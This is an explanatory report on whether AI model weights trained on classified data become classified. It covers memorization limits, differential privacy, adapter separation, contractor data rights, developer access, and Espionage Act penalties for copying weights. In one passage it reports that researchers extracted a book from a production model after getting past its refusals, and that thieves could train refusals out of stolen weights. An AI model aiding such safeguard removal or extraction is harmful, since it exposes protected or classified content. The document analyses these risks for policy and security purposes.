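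The Department of Defense's AI cybersecurity guide asks for records of where training data came from, partly because they help in "categorizing the resulting AI system". Categorizing a system means ranking how much harm would follow if it leaked data, corrupted it or stopped working, which is different from deciding whether it inherits the classification of its training data. The guide also recommends that teams review a system's outputs at least at each reauthorization, in case the system needs a different category. It tells data scientists to consult the data's owners and the relevant classification authorities about the risk of combining data, which leaves decisions about classification to the officials who already had that authority.

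ISOO's March 2026 notice on AI does not settle whether training on classified data makes weights classified either. Even a model that an agency retrains every month on Secret reports could count as "closed" under the notice's categories, and that label would not show whether its weights are classified.

A rule on weights may exist in an unreleased security classification guide. These guides apply to particular programs, so two offices could mark similar weights differently without knowing it. On October 5, 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small trial of an AI system that may eventually become the single reference for all the Pentagon's original classification decisions. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reports that hundreds of officials can now make those decisions and that, according to an Air Force notice,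 their old software led to outdated documentation and high error rates. If officials wrote a rule on weights, a single reference would make it easier to apply across the Pentagon.

For now, the engineers who run the training may be the first to judge whether the weights are classified, since they create the new file and have to mark it. They may be poorly prepared. Many people with clearances had never heard of derivative classification or could not explain it, according to ClearanceJobs' *What You Need to Know About Derivative Classification* (2020).

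### How much can weights remember?

If recoverable content matters, it helps to know how much text a file of weights can hold. For *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained hundreds of models with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion weights. They trained some of them on random strings, which have no pattern and can be predicted only by memorizing them. They then calculated how much each model had stored from how much its predictions improved. The models stored at most about 3.6 bits per weight.

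At that rate, an adapter with 100 million weights could hold at most 360 million bits, or 45 megabytes. A page of plain text has roughly 3,000 characters and takes up 3 kilobytes, so 45 megabytes is about 15,000 pages. The page limit could be higher for ordinary English, which is fairly predictable. Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that each letter adds only about one bit of information once the reader has seen enough of the preceding text, while computers normally use eight bits to store it. At one bit per character, the same adapter could hold about 120,000 pages.

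The much smaller adapter from the earlier example, with 131,000 numbers for a single table, could hold about 59 kilobytes. That is only 20 pages of plain text, but it is enough for a list of informants.

These figures are upper limits for whole models that the researchers trained from scratch, and an adapter may store less. But the limit is too high to reassure an agency. Ten thousand two-page reports contain about 60 million characters, or 60 million bits by Shannon's estimate. At that limit, the 100-million-weight adapter could store six times as much.

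By contrast, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B can't have memorized most of its original training data. It has 70 billion weights and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At 3.6 bits per weight, its capacity would be about 252 billion bits, or less than a fiftieth of a bit per token.

Even so, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues found that this model had memorized some popular books almost completely (*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, 2025). For about 42% of the first Harry Potter book, it could reproduce 50-token passages at least half the time. It had presumably seen the book many times, since copies and quotations are common online. The average amount a model memorizes is therefore a poor guide to how much it memorized of any particular document.

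Results also vary a lot between models. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models from 2025, using only the companies' own services. It recovered about 96% of the same book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after getting past its refusals, but only about 4% from GPT-4.1, which eventually refused to continue. Someone with stolen weights could remove the refusals by further training and make as many attempts as they liked.

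Unlike a bestseller, an intelligence report may appear only once in a training set. But reports on the same subject repeat the important facts, and engineers often run a small training set through a model several times. Mireshghallah and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of Memorization in Fine-tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, found that small adapters were less vulnerable to known extraction methods than fine-tuning only the model's final layer. This doesn't show that adapters are safe to train on classified data, especially Top Secret data.

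All of these tests look for exact or nearly exact text, but a paraphrase of a Secret sentence is also Secret. If a model gave the submarine's correct depth in different wording, it would reveal the secret, and these tests would not detect it.

### Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy is a method of training that limits how much any one example can affect the finished model. The software caps the adjustment that each example can make to the weights, and then adds random noise. Take two training sets, D and D′, that differ in a single example. For any set S of possible finished models, the training process M must satisfy:

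Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

When ε and δ are small, training is almost as likely to produce the same model without a given example as with it, so someone who examines the model can't learn much about that example.

Google trained VaultGemma, a model with one billion weights released in September 2025, this way from the start. Its ε is at most 2 and its δ is about one in nine billion, where an example is a passage of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. Since e² is about 7.4, including a particular passage can make any outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from the tiny allowance for δ. Google gave the model 50-token openings from its training documents and detected no cases in which it continued with the next 50 tokens. However, the protection reduced the model's performance to about that of ordinary models from five years earlier.

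The guarantee applies to individual passages rather than to facts, so it weakens when a fact is repeated. If ten passages contain the same fact, their combined ε can be as high as 20. An ε of 20 gives no protection in practice, because e²⁰ is about 485 million. Google acknowledged that the model will generally know a fact that many passages support.

This is a serious limitation for classified training. Differential privacy could help show that a model does not reveal an informant whose name appears in one short report. It could not show the same for a missile's range that appears in 50 reports, which is the kind of fact an agency wants the model to learn. The method is more promising for teaching a skill from classified examples, because the skill appears in all of them while the secrets mostly differ from one example to the next.

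### Which file carries the classification?

An agency that trains an adapter on Secret data has the unchanged base weights in one file and the adapter, which is probably Secret, in another. The order encourages similar separation in documents. When only a small part of a document is classified, the person preparing it should put that part in a classified addendum if practicable. An adapter is a close equivalent of that addendum. Anyone using the tuned model needs both files on a Secret machine.

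Engineers often merge an adapter into the base weights, because a single set of tables is simpler to run. In the earlier notation, the merged table is W′ = W + BA. If a base weight is 0.0200 and the adapter adds 0.0012, the merged file contains 0.0212, and no one can tell from that number which part came from the Secret reports. The agency would have to treat the whole merged file as Secret, including the developer's commercial product, the base weights, which nearly all of the developer's money went into.

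Anyone with both the merged weights W′ and the base weights W can recover the adapter's whole effect by subtraction, since W′ − W = BA, apart from small rounding errors. The difference is as classified as the adapter was. The same subtraction works after full fine-tuning, though the resulting file is as big as the model. This matters most when the base model is public, because a thief then needs only the merged file to isolate what the agency's data changed.

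A host can also recover the base weights by subtracting the adapter from the merged weights. But rounding may leave slight differences, in which case the file's hash would not match the developer's original. A host that wants an unclassified base file should therefore keep the one it received.

| Item | What it holds | Likely status if the agency's data is Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights, stored beside an adapter | Only what the developer put there | Unclassified, on a disk that staff handle as Secret |
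| Adapter | What the model learned from the agency's data | Secret |
| Merged or fully fine-tuned weights | The developer's model and the agency's changes together | Secret |
| Merged weights minus base weights | The agency's changes alone | Secret |
| Prompts, answers and logs | Text that users and the model wrote | Secret wherever the text is |
| Document index | Copies of passages, and numbers computed from them | Secret |

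### Prompts, logs and document indexes

The last two rows of the table involve no training. Much of agencies' classified work with AI uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the user's question. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who asks how many US warships are in the Persian Gulf. The software searches a private library of classified reports, passes the relevant details to a commercial model, and returns the answer. The model's weights do not store those details, and many of these systems delete the exchange when the session ends.

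The library itself is classified in the ordinary way because it contains copies of classified documents. To search by meaning, the software also converts each passage into a list of numbers called an embedding. Text can be recovered from embeddings, even though they look as opaque as weights. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) showed that 92% of 32-token passages could be recovered exactly. An agency should therefore classify an index of embeddings at the same level as the documents, even if the index stores no text.

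If an agency logs a year of Secret prompts and later fine-tunes a model on them, the resulting adapter is in the same position as one trained on reports. The rankings that Stackpole's analysts produce are also training data, and preferring one answer about a foreign navy to another can reveal which is true. Stackpole's design also makes the trained model find and cite documents before it answers, which makes the answers more reliable but doesn't remove anything from the weights.

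### Data at several levels

A model trained on Confidential, Secret and Top Secret data would presumably be Top Secret, as a document with paragraphs at all three levels would be. But unlike with a document, nobody can mark the model's parts separately, because training mixes the data together. A thousand Top Secret pages among a million Secret ones could therefore make the whole model unavailable on a Secret network.

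Need-to-know rules make this harder, because two people with the same clearance are often not allowed to see the same reports. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs the AI company Unstructured, told German that an Iraq analyst should not read what secret sources report about Chinese military technology. A model trained on reports about both countries could answer the analyst's questions about China. Engadget reported that Aalok Mehta, who used to lead AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, raised the same concern about the Pentagon's plan. Mehta worried more about secrets reaching military staff without the right clearance than about secrets reaching the public.

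Retrieval avoids much of this problem, because each library can have its own list of approved readers. An agency could do something similar for training by keeping one copy of the base weights and training a separate adapter for each level or program. The software would then load only the adapters that a user is allowed to see. The agency can copy a Secret adapter up to a Top Secret network fairly easily, but moving an adapter down to a lower network is much harder.

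A model might also produce information more sensitive than anything it was given. A post on a Canisius University blog illustrates this with two documents about invented creatures, one describing Omigars and the other describing Drevils, which bark. Given both, ChatGPT suggested that Omigars might not like the barking, which neither document mentioned. The same kind of inference from troop reports, sensor readings and the sensor's technical manual could reveal something that officials would classify at a higher level. According to the post, a Secret model that produced Top Secret information would itself become Top Secret, and the agency would have to take it offline and wipe the machine.

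That is probably right if an official has already classified the fact as Top Secret, since a classified fact keeps its level however someone arrives at it. If the fact is new and no classification guide covers it, someone with the proper authority would normally have to decide to classify it at the higher level. The order's compilation rule may allow that decision, but derivative marking alone does not raise information above the level of its sources. An official making an original classification decision must choose the lower level if there is significant doubt about which level is right.

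### Moving weights to a lower level

Downgrading information lowers its classification level, and declassifying it removes the classification entirely. The power to do either belongs to the official who first classified the information, that person's successor or supervisor, or someone with written authority to declassify. The engineer who trained the model usually has no such power. If the training data came from several agencies, each may have to agree, and any Restricted Data would involve the Energy Department as well.

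Waiting for declassification is slow. The order requires anyone who derives new material from several classified sources to list those sources and use the latest declassification date among them. A single report that must stay secret for 25 years could therefore keep an adapter classified for that long, even if the 100,000 other reports it was trained on became public next year. The list of sources would also be long, though an agency that keeps good records of its training data would already have one.

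Amaya and McDonald would allow downgrading only in rare, mission-critical cases. The agency would first have to identify what makes the data sensitive, such as the object in a satellite image, the sensor that took it, or the image's resolution and location. It would then need technical evidence that the model does not contain or reveal that element. It would also have to let testers try to extract it, and keep monitoring the model afterward. This is one contractor's proposal, but it fits the order reasonably well because it starts with the classified fact instead of the training set.

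The evidence would be hard to produce because testers can't prove that a model will never reveal a secret, however many times they try and fail to extract one. The Canisius University post considers having a Top Secret model check a Secret model's answers, but notes that connecting the two would be technically difficult and that there are endless possible questions. Several downgraded models could also reveal more together than each does alone. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security raised the same concern with Lawrence about declassified documents.

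Training a second model on the first one's answers, a method called distillation, still means training on classified data, because any answer that restates classified information is itself classified. Amaya and McDonald list distillation among the ways to reduce exposure, and it may well reduce how much exact text the second model retains.

Deleting particular knowledge from a trained model, known as unlearning, is not reliable enough yet. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang et al., 2025) tested methods that try to remove knowledge while keeping the model useful. On average, the models retained 21% of what they were supposed to forget. Storing the weights at lower precision, a routine way to save memory, raised the figure to 83%.

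An agency that needs a version for a lower classification level would usually do better to train a new adapter from the untouched base weights, using only documents allowed at that level. This takes more computing time than editing the old adapter, but the agency doesn't have to prove that it removed the higher-level information, because the new adapter was never trained on it.

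## What does a developer lose if its weights are classified?

Classification restricts who may see a file, not who owns it. A company can therefore fully own weights that none of its engineers may open. The developer's loss depends on which weights the agency classifies. If the agency classifies only a version that it fine-tuned on its own reports, the developer loses access to that customer's copy but keeps the original weights and its ordinary business. If an official classified the base weights of a commercial model, the developer could lose the whole product.

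The executive order classifies information wherever it is stored. File (a) contains the same numbers as the files in the developer's own data centers, so a valid decision to classify those numbers would cover every copy. The developer could then let only cleared employees handle them, in approved facilities, and could no longer use them to serve the public. An agency that wants to keep buying a company's models has little reason to classify one that is on general sale. These restrictions are more likely for a model that a company builds for the government, and for merged or fully fine-tuned weights, which may exist only on the government's network.

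### What the government's license allows

A developer owns its weights only in a loose sense. Copyright may not protect them at all, since no human author chose the numbers. In practice, the developer controls the weights by keeping them secret and making anyone who receives them accept limits. In federal contracting, those limits are called data rights, and they set out how the government may use, change and share a contractor's software and technical data. The contractor normally keeps title.

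Under its usual rule, the Pentagon accepts the license that a company offers the public for commercial software, as long as the license is consistent with federal law and meets the agency's needs. OpenAI's terms for sales through Carahsoft, which resells software to agencies, forbid customers to reverse engineer the service or to extract data except as the service permits. A customer with that license pays for the model's answers and gets no right to its weights.

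When a company develops software specially for the military, the default license depends on who paid for the development. *DoD Releases Long-Awaited Intellectual Property Guidebook for Acquisition*, a notice from the law firm Wiley, names three of the standard license categories.

| License | Who paid for the development | What the government may do |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited rights | The government | Use, change and share the software for any purpose |
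| Government purpose rights | Both | Use, change and share it for government purposes, normally for five years, after which the rights become unlimited |
| Restricted rights | The company | Run it on a limited number of machines, change it for its own use, and disclose it only in narrow circumstances |

Government purpose rights would worry a frontier developer most in the short term, because an agency could give a rival company the weights to maintain. The rival could not sell the model, but its engineers could study it. The switch to unlimited rights after five years matters less, since few five-year-old models have much commercial value.

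All of this assumes that weights are software, which isn't certain. Procurement rules treat datasets separately, and Law360's *How Gov't AI Protections May Affect Contractors' Data Rights* warns that a commercial license protects a dataset less reliably than it protects software. The Pentagon can push for greater rights if anyone modifies a commercial dataset while performing the contract. It has also taken a very broad view of what data it needs for "operation, maintenance, installation, or training", a category in which it gets generous rights. (Training here means teaching staff to use equipment.)

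An agency could argue that weights are a dataset because they are tables of numbers that a separate program reads. Nobody can operate the model without them, and fine-tuning during the contract modifies them. A developer would answer that the weights determine what the program does, so they work more like instructions than records. The developer's view seems closer to how a model works, but a careful company would name the weights in the contract rather than rely on that view. Burr & Forman's *DoD Updates Guidance on Acquisition of Contractor Technical Data* similarly recommends that all contractors match each thing they deliver to a specific license.

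The Pentagon's frontier AI awards are other transaction agreements, so they mostly avoid these default rules. Tillipman explains in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that such agreements contain restrictions, termination rights and ways to settle disputes only if the parties negotiated them. If an agreement doesn't mention weights, no standard clause covers them.

The Energy Department's data rights terms can vary by agreement. Its *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612*, written for the Genesis Mission on AI for science, include two versions of the data rights appendix, "Open" and "Proprietary", and each agreement uses one. A clause in Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract* provides a protective notice for "Model Data" developed under a related kind of agreement. The clause relies on a statute that allows such protection for up to five years.

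Tillipman points out that if an integrator such as Palantir holds the contract with the agency, the developer's rights may come from a separate commercial agreement with the integrator. In that case, the agency may never have promised the developer anything.

### The Pentagon's August 2025 supplement

The Department of Defense published its *Intellectual Property Guidebook for DoD Acquisition* in April 2025, replacing 2001 guidance that had favored acquiring only the rights the department absolutely needed. On August 25, about six weeks after the awards to the four AI companies, the department added a fifteen-page supplement on AI programs. *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (Trope, 2026), an article for business lawyers, quotes much of the supplement.

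The supplement's "Model Data" category includes the weights, biases and other parameters of trained models. The supplement describes this data as important for maintaining and retraining models and for modifying their behavior. If a program will retrain models or move them between platforms, its plan should address how the government will secure rights to the training data, the weights and the supporting documents. Other possible goals include letting the government or outside partners change the system, transferring it to allied forces, and maintaining it without depending on the original contractor.

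Trope counts nine references to retraining and considers it the supplement's main concern. He also points out that the phrase "if the program will retrain models" leaves open whether the agency, the developer or one of the developer's competitors would do the retraining. This matters more if the training data is classified, because a developer without clearances could not take part and might not learn what the training had changed.

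The supplement is advice to contracting officers, so it gives the government no rights in anyone's weights. It also lists the use of commercial technology and the protection of privately developed intellectual property among a program's possible goals. Trope suspects that the department wants to retrain models partly to escape the limits that developers place on their use. The reference to modifying a model's behavior makes that plausible, though an agency could also want to retrain a model because it misreads radar reports. Trope also suggests that the department might choose contractors by how freely they let it retrain models, but the evidence for this is weaker, since it consists of one vague sentence about types of data.

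The supplement could also affect whether base weights can be classified. The Pentagon's manual protects a company's independent research from classification unless the government acquires a proprietary interest in it. The broader the rights contracting officers buy in a model's weights, the easier it is to argue that the government has such an interest.

### Who owns a copy that the government has fine-tuned?

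No general rule determines who owns fine-tuned weights, and lawyers treat ownership as something to negotiate. An article in the National Law Review lists it among the key questions in defense AI contracts. Private companies have the same problem. In *Structuring Rights to AI/ML Outputs, Insights, and Improvements* (2024), the law firm Morgan Lewis gives an example in which the vendor keeps the original model and its pre-trained weights, and warns that the discussion of improvements may be long.

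If an agency's staff train an adapter on the agency's reports, the adapter is the government's work. The developer could claim it only if the license gave the developer ownership of modifications. The base weights remain under the developer's license.

Full fine-tuning or merging puts both parties' contributions into the same numbers. The restricted rights license is a sensible model for this case. It lets the government change a company's software but keeps the changed version under the same limits. Under that approach, the agency in the example could run file (b) but could not give it to the developer's rival, even if every number in it differed from the original.

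The answer may change if the government pays a contractor to do the training. Under the Pentagon's rules, the government's rights in each part of the software depend on who paid for it, down to the smallest part that is practical to consider. An adapter is easy to tell apart from the base model, so it is clear that the government paid for the adapter and the developer paid for the base. Merged weights have no separate parts, so the government could claim that both sides funded the whole file and that it has government purpose rights in all of it. Keeping the adapter separate would therefore help protect the developer's rights in the base model, as well as limit how much of the model is classified.

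Whether the agency may classify the result doesn't depend on who owns it, because the order also covers information "produced by or for" the government. That includes weights fine-tuned by the agency's staff or by a contractor on its orders. A developer could negotiate ownership of every improvement and still be unable to look at any of them.

A special version that the developer trained itself, such as Claude Gov, is a harder case. According to The Intercept, a disputed version of OpenAI's contract defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models designed for national security uses. An official could cite that clause to argue that OpenAI produced the refined weights for the government.

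A provision in all four companies' 2025 agreements may matter more. It lets the companies receive test datasets and briefings on military missions and threats, partly to inform how they develop their technology (The Intercept). If any of the briefings were classified, a company that used them in building its next model would have a weaker claim to the manual's protection for independent research.

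### What a developer needs before it can open its own model

Once weights are classified, their developer has to qualify for access like any other contractor. The rules are in 32 CFR Part 117, the federal regulation for cleared contractors, and the steps for qualifying come roughly in this order.

1. **A sponsor.** A company can't apply for a facility clearance by itself. An agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it, because particular work requires access to classified information.
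2. **A facility clearance.** For Pentagon work, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency examines the company's ownership and leadership. Certain senior managers need clearances of their own. If foreign investors could influence the company, it has to accept measures that limit their influence.
3. **Cleared staff.** Only US citizens can get an ordinary clearance. The rules allow limited access for other people in rare cases, and no higher than Secret. AI companies recruit all over the world, so the person who understands a model best may be ineligible to see the classified version.
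4. **Need-to-know.** The engineer's duties under a current contract must require access to that model. Having helped to build it is not enough.
5. **An approved place and computer.** The engineer must work in a facility and on a system that the government has authorized for that level, which often means traveling to the host's site.

Trope notes that a clearance takes many months, sometimes more than a year (as Anthropic's did), and often requires the support of a traditional defense contractor. If a developer starts the process only after an agency has fine-tuned its model, companies and agencies may have moved on to a newer model by the time the developer is cleared.

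Even a cleared engineer can't freely share a solution with colleagues at headquarters. If the model fails on a Secret report, the error log may contain text from the report, and the engineer's notes may be Secret too. Someone has to review them before the engineer can share them. The engineer also loses access when the contract ends, because the need-to-know ends with it. The regulation normally lets a company keep classified material for two years after a contract ends, unless the agency objects, but this helps only a developer that already had a copy in its own cleared facility.

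### What stops without access

The developer becomes less able to debug the model. Suppose the model in file (b) starts to invent the names of military units. The developer can test its own copy of the base weights, but if the fault came from the agency's training, that copy won't show it. The developer would then have to fix a model it can't run, using a description that leaves out the classified parts. An adapter works only with the base weights it was trained on, so the agency also has to retrain its adapter for each new release, perhaps without help from the people who know the new model best.

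Classification also makes safety monitoring difficult. When a company serves a model from its own data center, it can look for signs of misuse and change the model's safeguards. Fine-tuning can weaken those safeguards, even unintentionally, so a developer would want to retest the model after the agency fine-tunes it. Without access, it has to trust the agency to run suitable tests and report the results.

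Investigating a theft may be the hardest task. The access logs are on the classified network, and the agency may classify the investigation too. Suppose the administrator offers file (b) for sale online and a security researcher sends the developer a sample. Under the executive order, a leak does not declassify the file, so the developer's uncleared employees could not lawfully examine the sample to see whether it came from their model, and cleared employees could not do it on an ordinary office computer. With file (a), the developer could compare hashes in a few minutes.

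A developer also can't reuse improvements from the agency's training. Classified training might make a model much better at reading damaged documents or planning supply routes, but the company can't merge those changes into the product it sells to hospitals and shipping firms. Negotiating ownership of the improvements would help little if the company can't take them off the network. Its engineers could still apply general lessons about training methods, as long as those lessons reveal nothing classified.

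Finally, when the contract ends, the developer can't search the network to confirm that the agency has deleted every copy of the weights, including backups. At best it gets a signed statement from the host, and it may not be entitled even to that. Defense Acquisition Magazine (2026) describes the Pentagon's traditional license as fully paid-up and perpetual, which would let an agency keep the weights forever. It also discusses licenses that last for a fixed period or a certain amount of use. Such a license would give the developer a reason to demand deletion, but the developer would still depend on the host to carry it out.

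Most of these losses begin when the weights go onto a closed network, before anyone classifies them. Anthropic had a Top Secret facility clearance, and its base weights were probably unclassified, yet it told a court that it could not see its models after delivery. A clearance makes a company eligible for access, but the host or the contract still has to provide it. Classification adds to the losses mainly by ruling out the simplest alternatives to that access. The developer can't take a copy of the fine-tuned model back to its own laboratory, show it to uncleared experts, or openly examine a leaked version.

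### OpenAI's terms and Anthropic's experience

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which the company published the day after it reached its deal for classified networks, describes an arrangement that gives the developer much more access. The models run only in the cloud. OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the filters and other software that check how customers use a model. Cleared OpenAI engineers help the government on site, and cleared safety researchers stay involved. The company says it can run and update classifiers, which flag prohibited uses, and can verify for itself that the Pentagon respects OpenAI's limits.

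Anthropic's deployment was nearly the opposite, as it told the court. The company could presumably change Claude only by giving the host a new version to install.

| | OpenAI's published terms | Anthropic's deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | Cloud only | Palantir's platform, on Amazon's cloud |
| Safety software | OpenAI runs and updates it | Claude Gov records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see |
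| What the developer can see | Enough to verify its limits, according to OpenAI | Nothing, according to Anthropic |
| How the developer can stop use | By ending the contract if the Pentagon violates it | No "kill switch" |

Both companies had reasons to describe their access as they did. OpenAI was facing public criticism and wanted to show that it had kept control. Anthropic was answering the charge that it could sabotage military systems, and having no access helped its case. The California court accepted Anthropic's account as undisputed, but nobody outside the deal has been able to check OpenAI's.

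Other evidence fits what Anthropic told the court and suggests that the company could not see how the military used its model. According to press reports that Trope cites, an Anthropic employee asked a counterpart at Palantir how the military had used Claude after the US raid that captured Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later told Bloomberg that he did not know whether the company's tools had played a part in an airstrike on the first day of the Iran war (The Intercept).

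OpenAI's access may be less secure than it sounds. The contract also permits "all lawful purposes", so Tillipman asks which term would prevail if the safety stack blocked something the Pentagon considered lawful. In a January 2026 memo, Secretary Hegseth told the department to use models free of policy constraints that may limit lawful military uses. Ending the contract is also a limited remedy, because it comes after the violation. The Washington Post reported that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used its legal powers to keep the model until it had a replacement. Hegseth had also threatened to invoke the 1950 Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply its models without restrictions.

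OpenAI's post also barely covers theft. It contains no terms on who can copy the weights, whether the host must report a breach, or how the Pentagon would delete the model. A classifier that reads prompts would not detect an administrator copying files. The cleared engineers might, but only if the host lets them see the storage logs.

### The released contracts

The contract documents that The Intercept obtained should be the best check on these accounts. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the group that helped with the lawsuit, has posted them online. So far, they leave most questions about access unanswered. Only one of the released contracts, OpenAI's amendment of February 27, 2026, covers a classified deployment. In September, The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' equivalents.

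The government blacked out the entire text of that amendment's "System Oversight" section. It could contain the monitoring rights OpenAI described, or the Pentagon's own rules for supervising the system. The released papers for Google and xAI have no such section, but this is weak evidence that those companies have less access, since their classified agreements were not released.

The status of another OpenAI document, a version of an earlier amendment numbered P00003, is in dispute. It calls for models with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that this was the signed version. Hours later, after the reporters had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard the confirmation. Some days later, the lawyer said the document was not final and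 the correct one would follow. OpenAI says it rejected the language about refusals and the department agreed to remove it.

Both sides signed a paper on February 6 showing that OpenAI had accepted some version of the amendment. The government has not released that version, so the clause on "Mission Models" shows what the Pentagon asked for, which may not be what OpenAI accepted. Any argument that the clause makes OpenAI's refined weights "produced for" the government is uncertain for the same reason.

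### Why the government wants control without the vendor

The Pentagon's experience with aircraft and vehicles taught it to distrust dependence on vendors. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Army and Air Force lacked the technical data rights they needed to maintain some of their equipment. The Air Force wanted to repair its C-17 transport planes at its own depots in an emergency, but some suppliers refused to provide the data. The problem has lasted, and MeriTalk reports that none of five weapon programs in a newer GAO review fully met the Pentagon's policy.

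PilieroMazza's *DOD Releases Intellectual Property Guidebook* quotes the April 2025 guidebook's warning that a program without the necessary data and rights ends up "forced into a sole-source situation". The original supplier can then charge what it likes. Defense Acquisition University's *Software Acquisition* tells program managers to plan for another contractor or the government to take over the software. For an AI model, that plan would have to include the weights.

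The military also has a newer worry, that AI companies might object to how it uses their products. Google built image-recognition software for Project Maven, the Pentagon program behind today's Maven Smart System. More than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel the work. Google finished the contract but did not seek another. The dispute with Anthropic made this worry more urgent because commanders were already using Claude in operations. Tillipman argues that the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's terms partly because they removed the risk that a vendor would disable a model during an operation.

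Secrecy is another reason the government may want to adapt a model itself. An agency may be unable to describe the mission to the developer, and each company engineer with access could leak the mission or the data. The agency may also need to retrain the model within days of meeting a new threat, which leaves too little time to negotiate with a vendor.

These are good reasons for an agency to want a copy it can run and retrain by itself, but weaker reasons to exclude the developer altogether. In his January memo, Hegseth also told the department to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. An agency with full rights to last year's weights can keep retraining them, but it still needs the developer's cooperation to get the next model.

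## What would the Espionage Act add for someone who copies the weights?

For file (b), the weights trained on Secret reports, the Espionage Act adds a prison term of up to ten years for keeping the file at home or passing it to someone unauthorized, and up to life for giving it to a foreign government. For file (a), the base weights, the Act probably adds nothing, but this is less certain because the Act can cover unclassified files. Congress passed it in 1917, before the modern classification system existed, and its main offenses protect national defense information, a category that courts define.

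No single federal law makes every disclosure of classified information a crime. The Congressional Research Service's *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information* (2017) describes a patchwork of statutes that apply depending on the kind of information, the people involved and their intentions. The table lists the seven offenses that matter most for an insider at the host. The first five are part of the Espionage Act, and the last two come from separate laws.

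### The offenses and their penalties

| Offense | What the person does | Kind of information | Foreign recipient? | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 793(d) | Holds it lawfully, and willfully gives it to someone not entitled to it or refuses an official demand to return it | National defense | No | 10 years |
| 18 U.S.C. 793(e) | Holds it without authority, and willfully shares or keeps it | National defense | No | 10 years |
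| 18 U.S.C. 793(f) | Lets it go missing through gross negligence, or knows it is missing and fails to report that promptly | National defense | No | 10 years |
| 18 U.S.C. 794(a) | Gives it to a foreign recipient, with intent or reason to believe that it will injure the US or help a foreign nation | National defense | Yes | Life, or death in listed cases |
| 18 U.S.C. 798 | Knowingly and willfully discloses it, or uses it against US interests | Classified, about codes or communications intelligence | No | 10 years |
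| 18 U.S.C. 1924 | Knowingly removes it, intending to keep it in an unauthorized place | Classified | No | 5 years |
| 50 U.S.C. 783(a) | As a federal employee, gives it to a known or suspected foreign agent | Classified | Yes | 10 years |

Section 793, the U.S. Code's *Gathering, transmitting or losing defense information*, treats lawful and unlawful holders of the material differently. An administrator who sends file (b) straight from the Secret server to a buyer would probably fall under subsection (d), since the job gave lawful access to the file. David Aaron, a former federal prosecutor, explains in an article for Georgetown Law that even a cleared person no longer lawfully possesses defense information after removing it from an authorized location. An administrator who takes the file home on a drive and keeps it therefore falls under subsection (e), even if no official has demanded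 it back. The maximum sentence is ten years whether the administrator keeps the drive or gives it to a rival company.

Prosecutors can multiply that maximum by charging each document separately. After the FBI found a vast quantity of classified material in the home and car of Harold Martin, an intelligence contractor, prosecutors chose 20 documents and charged him with one count for each. He pleaded guilty to one count. Developers usually split a large model's weights into many files, so a prosecutor could try charging each file separately, though a judge might well treat them all as one document.

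If the administrator means to help a foreign country, copying file (b) is a crime even if the drive never leaves the building. Section 793(b) covers anyone who copies a document connected with the national defense with intent or reason to believe that someone will use it to injure the United States or benefit a foreign nation. The maximum sentence is again ten years.

Section 793(f) mostly concerns the administrator's colleagues. A supervisor responsible for the files who let staff plug private drives into a Secret server could be charged with gross negligence. A coworker entrusted with file (b) who learned of the theft and did not report it could also be charged. The report must go to a "superior officer", so the section does not require the host to tell the developer.

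The heaviest penalties come from section 794 of the U.S. Code's Title 18, *Gathering or delivering defense information to aid foreign government*. It covers delivery to any "subject, or citizen" of a foreign country, not just spies. Selling file (b) to a foreign engineer at a foreign AI company might qualify, if the administrator had reason to believe that a foreign nation would benefit. Attempts count too, so a sale to an undercover FBI agent posing as a foreign officer is enough. A court can impose the death penalty only if the crime led a foreign power to identify a US agent who died as a result, or if it directly concerned certain subjects such as nuclear weapons, war plans or communications intelligence. A model trained on intercepted messages could fall under one of those subjects.

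Section 798 of the U.S. Code, *Disclosure of classified information*, could also apply to such a model. It covers classified information about codes and communications intelligence, including anything the government learned by intercepting a foreign government's communications. Prosecutors do not have to prove that this information relates to the national defense, but they do have to prove that the administrator disclosed or misused it, so just keeping a copy on a drive is not enough.

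The simplest charge for taking file (b) home is section 1924, the U.S. Code's *Unauthorized removal and retention of classified documents or material* (2023). Congress raised its maximum prison term from one year to five in 2018. The section applies to any "officer, employee, contractor, or consultant of the United States" who gets the material through the job. A cloud company's administrator could argue that only the company is the contractor. Prosecutors evidently read the law more broadly, since they first charged Martin under it, and he worked for the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton.

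By contrast, section 783 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code (*Offenses*) clearly does not cover the administrator in the example. It covers employees of the government and of corporations that the government mostly owns. It would cover a civil servant who ran the same server and gave file (b) to a foreign agent. For a private contractor's employee, prosecutors would have to use section 794.

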